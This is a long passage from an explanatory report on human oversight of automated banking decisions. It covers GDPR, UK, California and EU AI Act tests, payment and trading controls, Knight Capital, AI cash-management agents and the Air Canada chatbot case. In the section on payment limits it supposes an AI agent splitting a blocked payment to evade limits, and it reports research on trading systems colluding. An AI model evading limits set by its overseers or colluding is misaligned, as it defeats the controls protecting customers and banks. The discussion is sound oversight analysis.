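The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Since February 5, 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision." Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how much the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example to predict whether she will repay a loan. The Act does not define "meaningful," but a government minister can specify by regulation which cases count as having meaningful human involvement.

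The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision." If a clerk has a "reject" button, the decision is not entirely automated, even if she never uses it. Parliament chose different words for banks and most other organizations, so for them an opportunity to intervene is probably not enough.

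The person must also be involved at the right time, "in the taking of the decision." The Act separately requires safeguards for solely automated decisions, including the customer's ability to obtain human intervention. A bank therefore can't argue that a refusal was never automated because the customer could have asked for a person afterwards.

The consequences are milder in the UK than in the EU. UK law has moved from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A UK bank may refuse the owner automatically if it tells her about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

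Official sources give little detail on what a reviewer must do. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on March 31, 2026. *Humans in the lead* (2026), produced by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) with the law firm Shoosmiths, recommends review that is timely, meaningful and competent, and more than "a token gesture." The CJEU decided SCHUFA after Brexit, so the ruling does not bind UK courts, though they may take it into account.

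### California's three conditions

California's regulations cover technology that processes personal information in order to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking." A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement. The regulations then define human involvement, which neither the GDPR nor the UK Act does. As the law firm Kegler Brown sets out, the reviewer must:

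- understand what the output means and how to use it in deciding;
- analyze the output together with anything else that bears on the case; and
- be authorized to settle the outcome, or alter it, in light of what the analysis shows.

If any condition is missing, the decision counts as made without human involvement. Suppose the employee who handles the owner's application understands the score and may overrule it, but her screen shows only the score and a button. She has no other information to analyze, so the refusal is automated. If the bank gives her the full file but requires a manager's permission to overrule the score, her review probably fails the last condition instead.

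The state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), had earlier proposed a wider definition that also covered technology used to "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking," which could include a score that a careful officer relies on. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the agency was turning a limited privacy law into broad regulation of AI, and argued that the right to opt out should apply only to significant decisions made without human involvement (CalChamber, 2025). The final text is much closer to the Chamber's position.

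The CPPA also removed the term "artificial intelligence" from the regulations. One commenter feared that companies would avoid the rules by calling their algorithms AI. The agency replied that the rules protect personal information whatever technology processes it. The same test therefore applies to an old scoring formula and a new AI agent.

Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, including lending, must comply from January 1, 2027. People can then opt out in certain contexts and find out how a business used the technology to decide about them. Many bank decisions will still be exempt, because California's privacy statute does not cover personal information already subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. The California test is therefore most useful to a bank as a model of what human involvement requires.

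### The AI Act classifies the system's purpose

The EU's AI Act instead lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, and a system intended for one of them must meet requirements such as those on accuracy and risk management. One listed use is evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals or establishing their credit scores. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the list. The model that scores the bakery's owner is therefore high-risk whether it rejects her on its own or only advises an officer.

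Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a bank could comply with it and still make solely automated decisions, which would need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR.

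The credit category does not cover a system that assesses the bakery's application for the $80,000 loan if the bakery is a company, even if the bank also checks the owner because she is backing the loan. The category covers access to essential services, which in the Commission's view include ordinary loans, mortgages and payment services but not premium credit cards or loans for travel. A provider that intends its model for both mortgages and vacation loans must treat it as high-risk. The category also covers a system that assesses creditworthiness and sets the interest rate in one process, but not a separate system that only sets rates.

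The Act also makes an exception for systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud, such as a tool that looks for forged income statements. The exception applies even if the bank later uses the tool's output to assess credit. It does not cover systems that detect money laundering, but these are outside the credit category anyway unless they are both linked to and intended for assessing creditworthiness.

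"Critical infrastructure" is a separate category in the AI Act, and it does not include banks. It covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Commission would limit it further to organizations that a member state has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. That directive covers banking, but the AI Act's category includes only some of the directive's sectors. An AI system that runs a bank's payments therefore does not count as high-risk under this category, even if many people depend on it.

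A system's power to act can matter more in infrastructure than in credit. The Commission treats a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but excludes an analytics tool that suggests how to improve traffic flow without directly triggering changes. The test is whether the system directly protects people or property from physical harm, so an AI pressure sensor in a water network also counts as a safety component, even though it does not act. A credit score causes no physical harm, but it can keep someone out of a home, and the Act covers it even when it only supports a person's decision.

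### Why profiling defeats the exemption

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some otherwise high-risk systems because they do not materially influence a decision. This is the closest the Act comes to recognizing decision support. A provider can rely on any one of four conditions, but the Commission says providers must interpret them narrowly.

| Condition | A task that could qualify in lending | A task that would not |
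|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Turn bank statements into a table | Label documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving completed human work | Clarify the wording of an officer's finished decision | Propose a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Flag decisions that depart from earlier ones, for proper human review | Propose a new assessment based on past decisions |
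| Preparatory task | Find the lending rules that apply | Recommend approval or refusal |

The last row excludes much of what banks call decision support. The Commission treats general information, such as references to relevant laws, as preparatory. It doesn't treat a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case that way, because it plays a decisive role in the assessment. Scores and rankings don't qualify as preparatory for a similar reason. The bank therefore can't make a scoring model exempt simply by requiring an officer to make the final decision.

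A system whose purpose is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles individuals, even if it performs only a narrow task that would otherwise qualify for the exemption. According to the Commission, profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her economic situation or reliability. Calculating a credit score for the bakery's owner is therefore profiling. Sorting applications by age alone is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgment about the applicants.

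The rule can also apply to a system that profiles the bank's employees. In the Commission's example, a system that looks for unusual hiring decisions also evaluates the recruiters who made them. It might otherwise have qualified under the third condition, but profiling the recruiters disqualifies it. The same reasoning would apply to a tool that checks past loan decisions by evaluating the loan officers' behavior.

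A provider also cannot avoid the Act by dividing the work. Suppose one AI agent retrieves the owner's file, another scores her and a third drafts the refusal. The first agent might qualify for the exemption on its own, but the Commission would treat all three as a single system if their joint output materially influences the decision. This is sensible because a provider could otherwise turn one high-risk system into several exempt ones without changing anything for the applicant.

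These readings come from draft guidelines that the Commission published on May 19, 2026. The consultation closed in July. As of November 20, the Commission had not adopted a final version, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

An amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring and critical infrastructure. A system already on the market by then falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. Some existing credit models could therefore remain outside the rules for years, although Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to the decisions they make.

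### Five hard cases

The table applies each test to five ways of dividing work between a system and a person. It assumes that the California rules apply and, except in the fraud case, that the bank uses an AI system to evaluate individuals for ordinary loans. The entries are interpretations of the texts, and a court could disagree.

| Case | GDPR and SCHUFA | UK | California | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
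| Clerk confirms every score | Automated if low scores almost always lead to refusal | Automated unless she meaningfully considers each case | Automated unless she meets all three conditions | High-risk |
| Cut-off rejects applicants before anyone looks | Automated | Automated | Automated | High-risk |
| Ranked queue whose bottom no one reaches | Probably automated | Probably automated | Unclear | High-risk |
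| Fraud block released on request | Automated; covered if the effect is significant | Automated; covered if the effect is significant | Automated; unclear whether a temporary block is covered | Excepted from the credit category |
| Officer edits a written recommendation | Depends on how strongly she draws on it | Depends on whether she considers the substance | Decision support if she meets all three conditions | High-risk |

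#### The clerk who confirms every score

A clerk who clears 240 applications in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. If she reads only the score and clicks "confirm," all three decision tests point to an automated decision. In practice, the system is acting alone, even if the bank records it as acting with approval.

The tests can give different results for a clerk who examines every file and still agrees with every score. In California she satisfies the conditions, which set no minimum rate of disagreement. In the UK her involvement is probably meaningful. Under SCHUFA the result is less certain, because the CJEU relied on how often a low score led to refusal, and her refusal rate would be the same if she accepted every score without reading the files. A bank that wants to show that she reviewed them needs records of what she examined.

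#### The cut-off

If the bank's software refuses everyone who scores below 500 and sends the rest to an officer, the refusals are automated decisions under all three tests, because no person considers them. For the applications that reach the officer, the software may still be providing decision support. A bank that describes the whole process as "human-reviewed" is therefore wrong about the applicants its software refuses, who most need the protection.

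Software that applies a simple cut-off, such as rejecting anyone under 18, makes an automated decision under the GDPR but isn't high-risk under the AI Act, because it doesn't evaluate anyone's creditworthiness. A fixed rule of this kind may not be an AI system at all.

#### The queue whose bottom no one reaches

A bank has money for 100 low-interest loans and receives 500 applications. Software ranks them by expected repayment. An officer reads from the top, considers each application carefully and stops when the money runs out at number 160. She may have made a real decision about each of those 160 applicants, but the other 340 get no loan even though no one has formally refused them.

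The main difficulty is whether the bank has made a decision about those 340 people. SCHUFA supports treating the ranking as a decision because, as the National Law Review explains, it was enough in that case that the score made a person ineligible in practice. But OQ had actually been refused, so the case does not settle whether a ranking alone is enough. In the UK, a court that found a decision would probably also find it automated, since no one looked at these applications. In California, the bank could argue that it made no decision about people it did not reach.

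The AI Act avoids this problem because it treats the system as high-risk before anyone applies. The Commission accepts that a credit score may take the form of a ranking, and the exemption does not cover ranking. If the officer eventually reads all 500 applications and the ranking sets only the order, the case for calling the ranking an automated decision is much weaker, though applicants at the bottom wait longer.

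#### The fraud block

The bank's fraud system blocks the owner's card as she pays a supplier. She calls, and ten minutes later an employee decides to release it. The GDPR and the UK Act treat this kind of human intervention as a safeguard, but the system still blocked the card without human involvement.

The result under both laws depends on how seriously the block affected her. Ten minutes without a card is unlikely to count as a significant effect, but several days without access to her wages might. The AI Act treats a credit score as high-risk even when it only advises an officer, but it does not treat the fraud system as a high-risk credit system even when that system blocks a card automatically. A bank therefore can't use the Act's categories as a substitute for authority classes.

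#### The recommendation an officer edits

A system drafts a recommendation to refuse the owner because her income is unstable. The officer corrects the owner's job title, softens a sentence and signs the draft. These edits show that the officer read the draft, but not that she considered whether to refuse. If she had checked the accounts, found a steady contract and changed the recommendation, she would plainly have made the decision herself.

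Both versions appear in the records as "edited by officer," so the difference between them is easy to miss. Under the UK and California tests, the bank needs evidence that the officer considered the substance. Under SCHUFA, it also matters how often officers reach a different result from the draft. Both versions are high-risk under the AI Act because the system evaluated the applicant and recommended an outcome. If the officer instead completes the decision and the system only improves its wording, the system may qualify for the exemption, provided it doesn't profile anyone.

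### How broad the test should be

If a test covers only decisions made without any person involved, a bank can hire a token reviewer to sign the same refusals, and the customer loses her rights. She may even be worse off than if the decision were openly automated, because someone has signed her refusal without considering it. This is a strong objection to reading "solely" literally, and it also applies to the UK's test for the intelligence services.

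CalChamber's concern about an overly broad test is also reasonable. Nearly every loan officer uses some score. If every score that helps her counts as an automated decision, the bank owes the same duties whether she spends an hour on the file or five seconds, so it has less legal reason to pay for the hour. A test that reduced those duties when she really reviews the file would give the bank a reason to have her do so.

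SCHUFA also makes a scoring agency's duties depend on how its customers use its scores, which the agency may not be able to observe. The same score can be an automated decision when sold to a bank that follows it almost automatically, but not when sold to a bank that treats it as one factor among many. The CJEU had good reason to close the gap between lender and agency, but its solution makes the agency's duties hard to predict.

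California's approach deals best with both objections because it covers decisions that get only token review without treating every useful score as a decision. Its weakness is that a bank can meet the conditions on paper. A training certificate shows that the clerk understands the score, and a job description shows that she may overrule it, but neither shows that she analyzes the file.

The pattern of outcomes, which mattered in SCHUFA, can help to check this, but agreement alone proves little because an accurate score and a competent clerk should agree most of the time. The more useful cases are low-scoring applications where the file contained something the score missed, such as a job that began last month. If the clerk refused those applicants at the same rate as everyone else with a low score, she was probably confirming the score.

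Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's category under the AI Act, so a bank has no reason to add a token one for that purpose. That is an advantage, but the Act doesn't settle who made a particular decision. A lender with careful officers and a lender that refuses applicants automatically can use the same high-risk model, and only the tests for automated decisions distinguish them.

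## Automated payments, trades and fraud blocks

A loan officer can read an application before deciding on it. No one can read every payment a large bank sends in a day, and in trading, the price may change before a person finishes reviewing the order. Firms that automate these decisions still keep people in control, but those people rarely decide on individual payments or trades.

### The arithmetic of approval

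The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a bank sends two million payments a day, and an employee spends one minute approving each. An eight-hour shift has 480 minutes, so the bank needs:

2,000,000 payments × 1 minute ÷ 480 minutes ≈ 4,200 reviewers

Now suppose that software flags 0.1 percent of the payments, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag:

2,000 flags × 10 minutes ÷ 480 minutes ≈ 42 reviewers

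The bank needs 99 percent fewer reviewers, and each payment they examine gets ten times as much attention. But the system sends the other 1,998,000 payments without human review. The most important human decision is now where to set the threshold for flagging a payment.

The threshold also affects how carefully reviewers can check each flagged payment. If the software starts flagging 0.5 percent of payments, the bank needs about 208 reviewers. If it keeps the original 42, they have two minutes for each flag. The bank may then be tempted to flag fewer payments, which shortens the queue but doesn't make the payments any safer.

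Hiring more people doesn't solve the problem in trading, because if a trader takes a minute to approve an order, the price may no longer be available.

### What takes the place of approval

Securities regulators have dealt with this problem for years. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule," in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through them. The EU's counterpart, usually called RTS 6, is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* of July 19, 2016. It covers investment firms that trade with algorithms.

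Neither set of rules requires a person to approve each order, but RTS 6 requires someone designated by senior management to authorize each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must also record who made each change and who approved it. Once an algorithm is authorized, the firm relies on five kinds of control.

A firm first sets limits on trading. Under RTS 6, it must limit the number of securities an algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and the number of markets it uses. Rule 15c3-5 requires limits on total credit or capital for each customer and for the broker as a whole. These limits help only if they are close to the firm's normal activity. *Market Access Rule*, published by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, lists common failings. Some brokers set thresholds that are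 unreasonable for their business, and some have no adequate procedure for approving changes to them during the day.

The second control checks each order before it leaves the firm. Under RTS 6, a price collar blocks orders outside a set price range, and other checks block orders that are unusually large or too numerous. If a stock trades at $50 and the collar is 10 percent, an order to buy at $80 never reaches the market. Rule 15c3-5 also requires controls designed to stop duplicate orders. According to FINRA's *Market Access*, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, with limited exceptions, so a customer can't loosen the limits on its own trading.

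At this stage, people return to handle exceptions. FINRA distinguishes "hard" blocks, which stop an order, from "soft" blocks, which an employee may release after a review. It recommends that the employee record the reasons and that a supervisor check them separately. Under RTS 6, a firm may send an order that its controls have blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances and after its risk managers verify the order and a designated person authorizes it.

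The third control is live monitoring. RTS 6 requires the responsible trader or an independent risk team to watch for disorderly trading while the firm is sending orders. Alerts must appear within five seconds. An algorithm can send thousands of orders in that time, so monitoring limits damage more than it prevents it.

RTS 6 requires a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. It can't reverse completed trades, so the firm also needs a plan for the positions it is left with. RTS 6 separately requires a throttle that automatically disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on.

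The firm reconciles its records with those of exchanges, brokers and clearing firms, and must do so in real time when they supply the information in real time. Reconciliation can reveal trades that the firm's own systems failed to record or recorded incorrectly. RTS 6 also requires an annual test at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) counts trading as algorithmic if an algorithm determines any single parameter of an order, even where people intervene. Algorithms that only route orders or process completed trades don't count. A firm can't avoid the EU's algorithmic trading rules by adding a person to the process, whereas under the GDPR, meaningful human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22.

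### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new program for retail investors' orders. Knight Capital Americas, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had changed its software to take part. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

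The change affected SMARS, the system that sent Knight's orders to the market. SMARS split "parent" orders, such as a customer's order for 1,000 shares, into smaller "child" orders. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped Power Peg when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

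Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one of them. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and no one noticed the omission. On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal to stop. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete, but SMARS never received that information.

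In the roughly 45 minutes the fault lasted, Knight's system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and short positions of about $3.15 billion in other stocks, and it lost over $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

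Knight's employees had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. When the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account. But their monitoring tool showed trades only after they happened, couldn't block orders, didn't show the account's limit, and fell behind when volume was high. Employees then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

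The most direct control Knight lacked was a check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and Knight had already bought them, this check could have blocked every further order. A capital limit connected to order entry would have been cruder but also effective. The account where the positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop trading. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in about a second.

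Knight had a price control that limited orders to within 9.5 percent of the market price. It didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that Knight received before the market opened, including the 212 orders. FINRA still lists excluding certain order types from price controls among brokers' failings.

Human approval of orders would probably not have helped. Someone reviewing customer orders would have correctly approved all 212 ordinary ones, because the error came afterwards. Someone reviewing the child orders would have faced about 1,500 trades a second, each of which could look normal on its own. A person could have helped earlier, when Knight installed the code, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have found the missed server and averted the event.

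Knight also had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

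The case also shows a problem with grading decisions one at a time. Sisodia proposes letting systems act automatically only where the consequences are fairly low, the action is easy to reverse and independent checks are strong. The consequences of a single order for 100 shares might be low enough to qualify, but those of 4 million trades are not. A firm should therefore grade both a system's typical action and the most the system could do before something stops it.

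### A trade, a new payee and a blocked card

The same controls don't suit every fast decision. Suppose the bakery's owner sends $12,000 to a flour supplier she has never paid before, and later that day her bank's fraud system blocks her card at a gas station. The table compares these decisions with a stock trade. It describes typical cases, but payment systems differ.

| | Stock trade | Payment to a new payee | Fraud block on a card |
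|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Often less than a second | Often minutes or hours | Seconds at the checkout |
| Reversibility | The firm can sell what it bought, but at the new price | Hard to recover once the recipient moves the money | The bank can lift the block, but the purchase may be lost |
| Who a false alarm harms | The trading firm, or the customer whose order it holds | The customer, and the supplier who waits | The customer and the merchant |

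The payment to the new supplier is the best candidate for approval before action. An employee can call the owner to check the account number, and a delay of half an hour rarely matters. If the money goes to a fraudster, the bank may never recover it. The bank could let routine payments to known suppliers go through and hold only large first payments, as long as its staff can examine every held payment.

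Fraud blocks have to be automatic because the customer is waiting to pay. They are also a kind of stop mechanism, but they stop someone else's activity. A trading firm that sets its price collar too tightly usually loses some of its own business, so it has a reason to fix the collar. But much of the harm from an overly tight fraud filter falls on the bank's customers, who can't see or change the setting. Counting prevented fraud doesn't measure that harm, so the bank also needs to count the legitimate payments it blocked.

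In the earlier illustrative example, if only one in ten of the 2,000 daily flags is really fraud, 1,800 customers have done nothing wrong. Customers also wait longer when many flags arrive at once. If all 42 reviewers are at work, they clear 252 flags an hour, so a burst of 500 on a Friday evening keeps the last customer waiting about two hours. The bank therefore needs enough reviewers for its busiest periods, not just its average workload.

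The bank must also decide what happens to a hold that no employee gets to review. The $12,000 transfer should probably stay on hold, because releasing it by default would let a fraudster succeed just by waiting. For a $20 fuel purchase, texting the cardholder to confirm it may be better than leaving her without a card until an employee is free.

### An AI agent as cash manager

AI agents might decide when banks send payments. Banks send large payments to each other through real-time gross settlement systems, which settle each payment individually. To pay, a bank needs money in its account, and borrowing it from the central bank ties up collateral. A cash manager can save money by delaying payments until other banks' payments arrive. If too many banks wait for each other, payments can stop altogether, which economists call gridlock.

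Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, tested whether a general-purpose AI model could make these decisions. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published the working paper, but the views are the researchers' own. They gave OpenAI's o3 model, which had no special training for the task, three short written scenarios and ran each one ten times in separate sessions.

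| Scenario | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting; an urgent $10 payment may come next | Delay both small payments | 10 of 10 |
| The bank has $10 and payments of $1 and $2 waiting; a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Send $1, hold $2 | 9 of 10 |
| The bank must choose how much money to set aside for three periods, with likely incoming payments and costs for delay and borrowing | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

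Aldasoro and Desai conclude that the agent closely replicates prudent cash management. Its answers are reasonable on the whole, but giving the same answer repeatedly doesn't make it correct, and each scenario gives some reason for doubt.

In the first, the researchers varied the chance of an urgent $10 payment. The agent delayed both small payments in all ten runs, whether the chance was 50 percent or 0.5 percent. Suppose delaying an ordinary payment costs 1 cent per dollar, so holding both costs 2 cents. If the bank sends them and the urgent payment comes, it will be short of money and have to delay that payment. At a 50 percent chance, holding the small payments is cheaper if delaying the urgent one costs more than 0.4 cents per dollar. At 0.5 percent, that cost would have to exceed 40 cents per dollar. The prompt gave no costs, so the agent's answer isn't necessarily wrong, but giving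 the same answer across a hundredfold change in risk looks more like a rule of thumb than a calculation.

The researchers acknowledge that the second answer isn't fully optimal. Whether the bank sends $1 or $2, it can cover the urgent payment only if the incoming $2 arrives. Sending $1 therefore settles half as much with the same chance of a shortage, although the shortage would be smaller.

The third answer is sensible given the costs in the prompt, but part of its reasoning is wrong. In its summary, the agent put the probability of having to borrow at 0.00045 and considered only the case where both incoming payments fail to arrive. The bank is short if either one fails and the urgent payment comes. With a 99 percent chance for each incoming payment and a 90 percent chance of the urgent one, the probability is about 0.018 if the events are independent, or 40 times the agent's figure. A person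 who checked only the $5 would have missed this error, which could matter if the decision depended on the risk of borrowing.

In another test, an agent based on GPT-5 opened an online form and answered multiple-choice questions by itself. Some questions described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent between $1 million and $5 million. The agent tended to ask for human intervention in such cases. This is encouraging, but no money would have moved if the agent had chosen badly.

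Both models are now more than a year old, so the tests are a poor guide to what current ones can do. The tests also involved only one agent and left out the rules of real payment systems. Aldasoro and Desai are more cautious in the abstract of the *Journal of Financial Market Infrastructures* version than in the working paper's. They ask whether such models can "assist with" cash management in "stylized" scenarios, whereas in the working paper they asked whether an agent could "perform" it. Banks already use fixed rules for many simple, non-urgent payments, and these rules give the same answer every time. An agent would have to do better than such rules to justify the same authority.

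### Agents that already move money

Real uses are still at an early stage. Payment Expert's *IMF argues against AI payments* (2026) reports on an April paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which finds the first uses in online shopping and cross-border payments but describes adoption as experimental. Han writes that JPMorgan Chase, Visa, Mastercard and others are already deploying multi-agent systems for wealth management and agent-initiated purchases. Both accounts can be true, because a large company can deploy an agent that handles few payments or leaves final approval to the customer.

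A fixed program that pays approved invoices three days before they are due would handle the same invoices the same way each time. If the bakery's owner instead tells an agent to "keep suppliers paid and avoid an overdraft", it might pay early, move money from savings, or ask a supplier for more time. Its choice can change if a tool returns new information or the provider updates the model. Han also finds that changing how several agents pass work to each other can change their actions even when the model stays the same.

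The difference isn't absolute, because some trading systems already learn from experience. Sisodia cites research by a Wharton team in which such systems could collude without communicating. Limits on order size would not prevent such collusion, because every order could be small.

The rules for algorithmic trading apply to AI, although lawmakers didn't write them with agents in mind. In February, ESMA (2026) published a non-binding briefing for national supervisors that touches on AI. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a note by the law firm Macfarlanes, says that RTS 6 doesn't mention AI explicitly, but that ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments. If a provider updates its model every few months, an annual assessment could miss several changes.

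RTS 6's requirement to authorize substantial updates has a similar weakness. It works well when the firm installs the update, as Knight did, but if an outside provider changes a model that the firm uses over the internet, the firm may not know there is an update to authorize. RTS 6 holds a firm fully responsible for software it buys, so the firm would need advance notice of changes from the provider, or would have to test the model itself often enough to detect them.

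### Whether the old limits are enough

Limits built for fixed algorithms still work on agents. If a bank's payment system blocks transfers above $10,000, it will block a $12,000 transfer whether fixed code or an agent sent it. The limit only works if the agent can't change it, which is also why a broker's customers may not set their own limits.

But an agent might get around these limits just to finish its task. If it can't send $12,000, it might send two payments of $6,000 or pay by card. A total limit like the one in Kurz and colleagues' payment model prevents this only if it covers every account and tool the agent can use. Some brokers already struggle with this. FINRA finds that they rely on several separate control systems and fail to consider them together.

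A payment limit also has less to compare a transaction with. A price collar can catch a bad order by comparing it with the current market price, but no market price shows whether a $9,000 payment to a new flour supplier is a mistake. Before the money leaves, the bank or the bakery would need to match the payment to something the agent didn't create, such as a purchase order or a delivery record.

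Stopping an agent is also harder than stopping a trading algorithm. A trading firm can cancel an algorithm's open orders and deal with the positions that remain, but an agent may be halfway through a longer task, such as selling investments to pay a tax bill. If the bank stops it after the sale and before the payment, the customer has sold her investments but still owes the tax. A stop mechanism for agents should therefore come with a plan for unfinished tasks and an employee to take them over.

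The hardest problem is one that a single bank's limits don't cover. The IMF paper warns that agents with similar models and signals could act in unison and create stress. In Aldasoro and Desai's first scenario, holding back small payments was prudent for one bank. If agents at twenty banks did so on the same afternoon, each could stay within its limits while payments between the banks stopped. Aldasoro and Desai didn't test agents together, but suggest simulating many of them in one payment system to study gridlock before banks rely on agents.

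## Decisions that reach the customer directly

If a chatbot tells a customer the wrong refund policy, she may spend money because of the answer, and the firm may then have to compensate her. An order limit, which can stop a trading algorithm from buying too much stock, can't prevent this kind of error. A firm therefore has to decide what a customer-facing system may tell people, as well as what it may do for them.

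### Information, commitments, grants and refusals

A customer-facing system can give information, make a commitment, grant something, or refuse or withdraw something. The table shows how mistakes differ among these four actions when the customer is the bakery's owner.

| Function | Example | Who a mistake harms | What the bank can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give information | The chatbot says a transfer will arrive in two days | The owner, who plans around the wrong date | The answer, but not what she did because of it |
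| Make a commitment | The chatbot promises to waive a $300 fee | The bank if it keeps the promise, the owner if it doesn't | Little, once she relies on the promise |
| Grant | The system refunds $80 | Mostly the bank | The refund, if the bank acts in time |
| Refuse or withdraw | The system cancels her overdraft | The owner | The cancellation, but not the payments that failed meanwhile |

A system that gives information needs permission to answer certain questions from sources the bank has checked. It needs more authority to make a commitment, because a commitment binds the bank. A loan officer who may not approve an $80,000 loan may not promise one either, and the same should apply to a chatbot. When a system grants requests, the bank's main protection is a limit on their value, but that limit does little about wrong refusals, which cost the bank almost nothing at first. A refused customer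 needs reasons and a person who can reconsider the decision. The dispute agent described earlier reflects this difference by issuing small refunds on its own and sending every refusal to an employee.

In conversation, giving information is easy to confuse with making a decision. A customer may reasonably take "You qualify for a refund" as a promise. Information can also amount to a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the main US rules on consumer lending, gives an example in its official commentary. If a lender tells someone that it would not approve her mortgage because of a past bankruptcy, the CFPB treats this as a denial of credit, even if she only asked a question. A bank whose chatbot gives that answer owes the customer a formal notice, perhaps without knowing it.

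### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A wrong answer can create a legal obligation for a firm in at least two ways. It may form part of a contract, or the customer may rely on it and lose money, which can make the firm liable for negligent misrepresentation. A well-known example of negligent misrepresentation is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in the Canadian province of British Columbia.

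Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on November 11, 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. These are reduced fares for people traveling because of a death in the family. The chatbot said customers who had already traveled could still apply for the lower fare, and should "do so within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued." Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

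Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed applying for it later. Moffatt bought a flight to Toronto for $794.98 and a return flight for $845.38, both in Canadian dollars, and applied for the reduction on November 17. Months of emails followed. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not refund the difference.

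Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the website, and it relied on its tariff, the document that contains its contract terms.

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions," which he called "a remarkable submission." Later accounts often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to Air Canada, but it is Rivers's summary of an argument that the airline did not explain.

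Rivers found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt lost money by relying on the answer, and this reliance was reasonable because a customer had no reason to think one part of the website was more trustworthy than another. Air Canada's argument about the tariff failed because it never gave the tribunal the relevant text.

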